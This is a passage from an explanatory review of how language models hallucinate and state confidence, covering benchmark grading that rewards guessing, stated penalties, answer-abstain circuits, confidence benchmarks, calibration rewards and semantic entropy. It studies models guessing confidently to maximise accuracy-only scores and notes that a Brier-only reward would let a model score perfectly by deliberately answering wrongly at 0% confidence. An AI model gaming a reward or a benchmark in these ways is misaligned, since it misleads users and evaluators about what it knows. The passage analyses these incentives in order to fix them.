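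Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Hallucination is therefore unavoidable only for base models that predict text well. The theorem also doesn't cover assistants that can look up a birthday online.

An assistant that declines to guess is badly calibrated as a predictor of the text people write, but it may still be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident in an answer.

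However, a model can lose its calibration to text and still make errors. One that gives everyone the birthday 1 January is badly calibrated and nearly always wrong. The post-trained models in the previous section had mostly become miscalibrated in this way, with too much confidence in their best guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

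### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even when the guess is unlikely to be right. For example, a model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get two or three right by luck, but it would score nothing if it answered "I don't know" each time.

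Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one that contains hallucinations, so a model may also score higher on WildBench by making something up than by saying it doesn't know.

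The traditional remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when $p(1 + L) > L$. The model should therefore answer only if $p$ is greater than the threshold

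$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint that would set the threshold at two thirds.) Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

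Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. First, they would state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise the model has no instruction on how cautious to be, and no single level of caution suits both a pub quiz question and a question about a lift's load limit. Second, they would add penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

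Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows how stating the rule can affect results. The first three columns of figures are for plain questions, and the last is for questions with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

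o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher. Its accuracy rises by only 5.8 percentage points, while the share of questions it answers rises by about 62 points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so it had been right to abstain on most of those questions.

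### An experiment with stated penalties

The main experiment tests whether a developer who cares about benchmark scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The method was a consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice and then checks whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't.

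Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Penalty not stated, $L = 0$ | Penalty not stated, $L = 1$ | Penalty stated, $L = 0$ | Penalty stated, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
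| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from 44% to 14% but also lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

When the penalties are stated, the check improves every model's score. Scores also improve at $L = 0$, but through a different method. Wrong answers carry no penalty there, so abstaining has no benefit, and the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that the check improves scores under a penalty even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps on its own, because the models adjust to it. Without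 the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was.

The models generally abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at $L = 3$ means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At $L = 9$, fewer than 90% were right. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, and changing how a test is scored doesn't remove it from existing models.

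### How far the incentives explain the guessing

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises a useful method, but not that leaderboards made today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks score answers. It is a reasonable inference that this scoring influences how companies train their models, since companies publish the scores. The same argument applies to any post-training reward that treats "I don't know" as a failure.

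Developers can also penalise errors in their own training, however leaderboards score them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with an explanation that puts much of the responsibility on evaluations.

The paper acknowledges that open rubrics are limited in practice because users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests but still guess in ordinary conversation. The scoring also does not allow for hedged answers such as "probably 1962, but check". *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that accounts for how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, including "I don't know". It adapted 12 benchmarks to this score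 and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found the intermediate step through Texas in the question about Dallas, also examined what determines whether the model answers or abstains. In that model, declining to answer is the default. When a question mentions a well-known person such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activations that respond to familiar names suppress the default, and the model answers. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name activations for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

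This suggests how some hallucinations arise without any interference. The signal responds to a familiar name, even when the model lacks the information about that person needed to answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. This could also explain invented references, many of which attach a made-up title to a real author.

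### A correction that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten post-trained open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that can't be answered, either because no definite answer exists or because the accompanying text lacks the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, they measured the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible first token. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

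The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the smallest Gemma 3.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by giving each component of a model a dial between off and on. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial on and, separately, pressure to turn every dial off. Most dials moved with the pressure. The components whose dials did not, typically about 5% of the total, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining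 act mostly in the last fifth of the model, after the preference for answering has built up.

Strengthening each group had the expected effect, but at a price:

| | Unanswerable questions the model answers | Answerable questions it declines |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

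Greatly amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but amplifying the other group, even a thousandfold, never eliminated the unsupported answers.

However, the names of the two groups oversimplify what their components do. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often. In 31.7% of cases they switched from abstaining to answering, and in only 3.4% they switched the other way. Those components also carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, and without them the model can no longer distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

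Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer or abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin, and reduced unnecessary refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. Models can therefore get better at abstaining without abstaining more often. An existing detector that uses a model's full activations did nearly as well, with an average AUROC of about 0.84 against the classifier's 0.86, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on finding the circuit.

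The two studies found that Claude abstains by default and the smaller models move towards an answer by default, in each case unless a signal stops them. Both findings may be right, because the studies examined different models and different questions. Neither study tested whether grading incentives produced these mechanisms. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help to test this. Nguyen and colleagues also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that SimpleQA and the birthday example concern.

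### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the test came out, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

The test's "hallucination rate" is not the share of a model's answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, defines it as

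$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate here measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It excludes right answers, so a model that got 95 out of 100 questions right and the other five wrong would have a rate of 100%.

On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, according to the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right. The Gemini figures are for high effort, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are for maximum effort.

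Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. From the net score and the hallucination rate, one can work out roughly what each model did:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Right | about 59% | about 65% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 17% |
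| Partly right or not attempted | about 37% | about 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has higher accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when each error subtracts a point, so which model looks better depends on the scoring. Excluding partial answers, about 21% of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures are more useful than the hallucination rate for deciding whether to believe an answer, but they apply only to questions as hard as the ones in this test.

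Guessing can fall sharply from one model to the next. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The incentives have also begun to change, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests behind the firm's main model ranking.

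## Asking a model how sure it is

A model's stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "very likely", that it gives when asked how sure it is. This confidence refers to the claim itself, so it isn't split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". But the model generates it token by token like any other text, and small changes in the request can change the number.

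### How the request changes the number

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a percentage. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared it with four other prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- The model reasons step by step before giving its answer and confidence.
- It gives a confidence for each step, and the researchers multiply these together.
- It lists several guesses with a probability for each.
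- It judges the answer in a new chat, where nothing marks the answer as its own.

No prompt was best on every task. The new chat helped GPT-4 most consistently, while the list of guesses helped GPT-3.5 most. With the simplest prompt, models mostly stated multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, and GPT-4's average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.627. Some apparent gains in calibration were useless in practice. When GPT-4 reasoned first on a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was just 0.064, but nobody could use the stated confidence to pick out the wrong answers, because it was the same for every answer.

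*Just Ask for Calibration*, also from 2023, tested both lists of guesses and verbal phrases. For the phrases, GPT-4 chose from options ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase into a probability, using either a survey of 123 people or GPT-4's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen that phrase. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on trivia, science exam questions and questions that attract common misconceptions.

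| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a percentage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with percentages | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, converted using the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, converted using measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Every form of stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among the samples. Asking for four guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets, much as people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The method in the last row did best on those sets, but it requires other questions with known answers.

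The choice of scale also affects the answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that on the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the replies from six models. A scale from 0 to 20 made the models' confidence more informative about whether they were right. The models still preferred round numbers when the scale had irregular endpoints. So a reply of 85% probably means little more than "high", and a reply of 90% probably means much the same.

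### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep the questions private so that models can't train on them. There are 50 of each kind:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table
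- precise calculation, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

The prompt has the model choose one of four options and give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Guessing at random and always giving 25% confidence yields an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is the baseline.

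Each model answered all the questions three times, and the table shows the averages. The last column gives a second baseline, the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy would get if it stated that accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score for one constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
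| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
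| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline, but that baseline is a good score, because the guesser correctly expects to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was worse than the baseline but better than it would have been if it had given the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence numbers carry some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than it would have with a constant confidence. Nearly all of its numbers were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

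The top three are effectively tied, since the scores of the two best models varied by about 0.01 between runs. The human result comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The reported accuracy of 70.5% also doesn't match the volunteer's results by category (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%), which average 66%. So the benchmark can't show how models compare with people in general.

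On the unknowable questions, models usually gave their confidence as 25% but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and consider it safer than overconfidence. They don't explain why the guesses were so good. The models may have learned what colour kiosks in Madrid tend to be, which would make some wrong options easy to reject. The prompt also gives 25 as the figure for a guess, so a model that identifies a question as unanswerable can copy that number without estimating its chances.

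A model can earn a fairly good score on the test by stating high confidence on calculations and 25% on kiosks, which requires it to recognise the kind of question but not to assess its own answer. The scoring also treats a refusal as a random guess at 25%, which is penalised less than a confident error. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and across the models most refusals on word lookup were refusals to quote copyrighted books. All 200 questions are in English, outsiders can't check them, and the test doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

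### Whether stated confidence is only more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, object that a model asked for its confidence simply produces more text. They argue that it has learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. All three have ties to the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a rival kind of model trained on numerical records. Still, others have tested a prediction that follows from their objection, that a model's stated confidence should follow habits of speech and have little to do with its accuracy.

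The preference for round numbers fits this prediction, and so does the behaviour of small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B a set of 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while a probe on its last-layer activations reached 0.805. Cacioli's earlier *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven post-trained models, and Cacioli reports that models of this size state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

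An older experiment counts against the objection. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was much worse at it than people, so imitating human confidence wouldn't have worked. The 10,000 training examples covered addition and subtraction, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and its median accuracy on these was 65%.

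On these questions, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did no better than the constant. GPT-3 may also have learned mainly which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. The training target was its average accuracy on each kind, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target if GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

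Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the model's success rate from its activations before it began to answer. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The two probes used directions almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 for identical directions, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

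The research on truth directions showed that angles near 90° are weak evidence on their own, so Miao and Ungar also found ten directions for each property. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets of the same size. This supports the view that these models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but make little use of it when they state a confidence.

Their claim that reasoning makes the problem worse is less convincing. For both confidence and accuracy, they averaged the model's activations at high values and at low values, and took the difference as a direction. When the model only rated itself, the two directions partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate itself and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were largely opposite. But in the prompt they print, the rating comes first, and they took the activations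 before the model wrote anything. The reasoning therefore can't have disturbed the rating, although the prospect of solving the problem may have.

Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they steered the model along its confidence direction by an amount expected to make its stated confidence roughly match the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy information comes from the probe, though, so anyone able to run the probe could read its estimate directly.

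These results support a weaker form of the objection. Small models asked how confident they are mostly produce a habitual phrase, but they also have other information to draw on. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which found that models compute a confidence value while they write an answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked. That value explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Nobody has tested whether the near-right angle persists in the largest models.

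### Rewarding honest reports

If the information is present, training might teach a model to state it. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B by sampling ten answers to each question and setting a target confidence from 5%, if none were right, to 95%, if all were. The first attempt, which was preregistered, failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state high confidence for everything. A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.774. The model then stated 95% for about half its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for nearly all the rest, of which 22% were right. However, its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

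Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built honesty into the reward for reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

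$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average and stating 100% scores 0.40. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

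That second property is easy to lose. The table shows the highest expected reward for an honest report under three rules.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier score | Brier score alone | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive, because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalises errors so heavily that, even with the same reward, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

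Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. Training with a reward for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, training for correctness alone raised ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the Brier term reduced it to 0.21. Asking the model trained for correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from the reward.

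An average error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. In the three small reasoning models they examined, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, and they prove that the training pressure on any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, training will barely make it more common, even where 30% is exactly right.

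Training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward left its confidence concentrated on a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they add a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. They select equal numbers of examples for every target value, so the model gets used to stating low confidence as well as high. From wrong answers, the model learns only to state low confidence, not to reproduce the reasoning.

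The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
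| Extra stage, then correctness and Brier score | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

After this training, the model was better calibrated with a fine scale than with a coarse one. On mathematics, ECE was 0.086 with percentages and 0.159 with only "low", "medium" and "high". Models without such training seem unable to use a fine scale, which may be why Dai and Wang found that fewer steps helped.

### Stating what a wrong answer costs

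Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can tell it how much errors matter. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, lists principles such as truthfulness and humility, and states how answers will be scored: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Like the stated penalties on SimpleQA, these scores set a confidence threshold, in this case 70%, above which answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

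They compared this with a plain question and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions concerned obscure facts.

| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | Full prompt with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | answers 97%, 53% of them wrong | answers 29%, 22% wrong | answers 56%, 36% wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | answers 100%, 44% wrong | answers 70%, 33% wrong | answers 71%, 32% wrong |
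| Llama 3 8B | answers 96%, 68% wrong | answers 0.2%, 12% wrong | answers 45%, 52% wrong |

Under the simple instruction, Llama answered almost no questions and GPT-5 mini withheld many good answers. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking for a best guess after every "I don't know". GPT-5 mini had given only 47% of the answers it could get right, compared with 81% under the full prompt. It was still overconfident under the full prompt, where 36% of its answers were wrong. A calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 70% confident would be wrong less than 30% of the time. Collecting all of GPT-5 mini's answers and keeping the same number, chosen by highest stated confidence, worked slightly better, with 32% wrong.

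Models seem to treat the announced scores as a hint about how cautious to be, rather than using them to calculate when to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, answering became worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed (41.8% before, 42.5% after). Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 did cut that share, to 28.5%. But GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it could get right, even though "I don't know" was then worth forty times as much as a right answer.

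## Comparing repeated answers and setting thresholds with guarantees

A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing tends to give different ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers therefore gives a rough measure of uncertainty. This method doesn't require token probabilities or rely on the model's stated confidence. The two-answer check that improved scores on SimpleQA is about the simplest version.

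### Semantic entropy

Comparing the answers word for word would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as a disagreement. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2023, called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further and tested it widely. The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
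2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" entails nothing by itself.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. The standard version calculates $p_c$ from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting answers instead works about as well, so the method also works on models that return only text.

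A still simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group. The two measures usually agree, but not always:

| Sizes of the groups | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7–2–1 split, and so looks more certain, because it contains fewer distinct answers. But the most common answer has a 70% share in the 7–2–1 split and only 50% in the even one. Someone who wants to know whether the most common answer is right should probably use that share instead of entropy in this case. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that for multiple-choice questions, grouping answers by meaning is the same as grouping them by letter. Semantic entropy is then another way to summarise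 a vote.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, given the same prompt. They tested six chat models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a probe trained on labelled answers 0.687. The probe did even worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, a problem that semantic entropy avoids because it needs no labels.

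The grouping step also makes mistakes. One question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

### Cheaper versions, and versions for long answers

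Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) replaces the sampling with a linear probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations. The training targets are entropies, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one run of the model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the sampling but estimates the entropy with Bayesian statistics, which takes much less compute.

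Long answers need a different procedure. Two sampled biographies of the same person may differ because one focuses on family and the other on career, even if the model knows everything in both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and they averaged the entropy over the questions about each claim. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. A version of P(True) did slightly better only after the 20% most doubtful claims were excluded.

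*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a shortcut that samples 25 new responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or ignore the claim, and computes the entropy over these three groups. A claim contradicted by all 25 responses therefore gets an entropy of 0, the same as a claim supported by all 25. Counting the supporting responses would distinguish the two.

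### Errors that repeat every time

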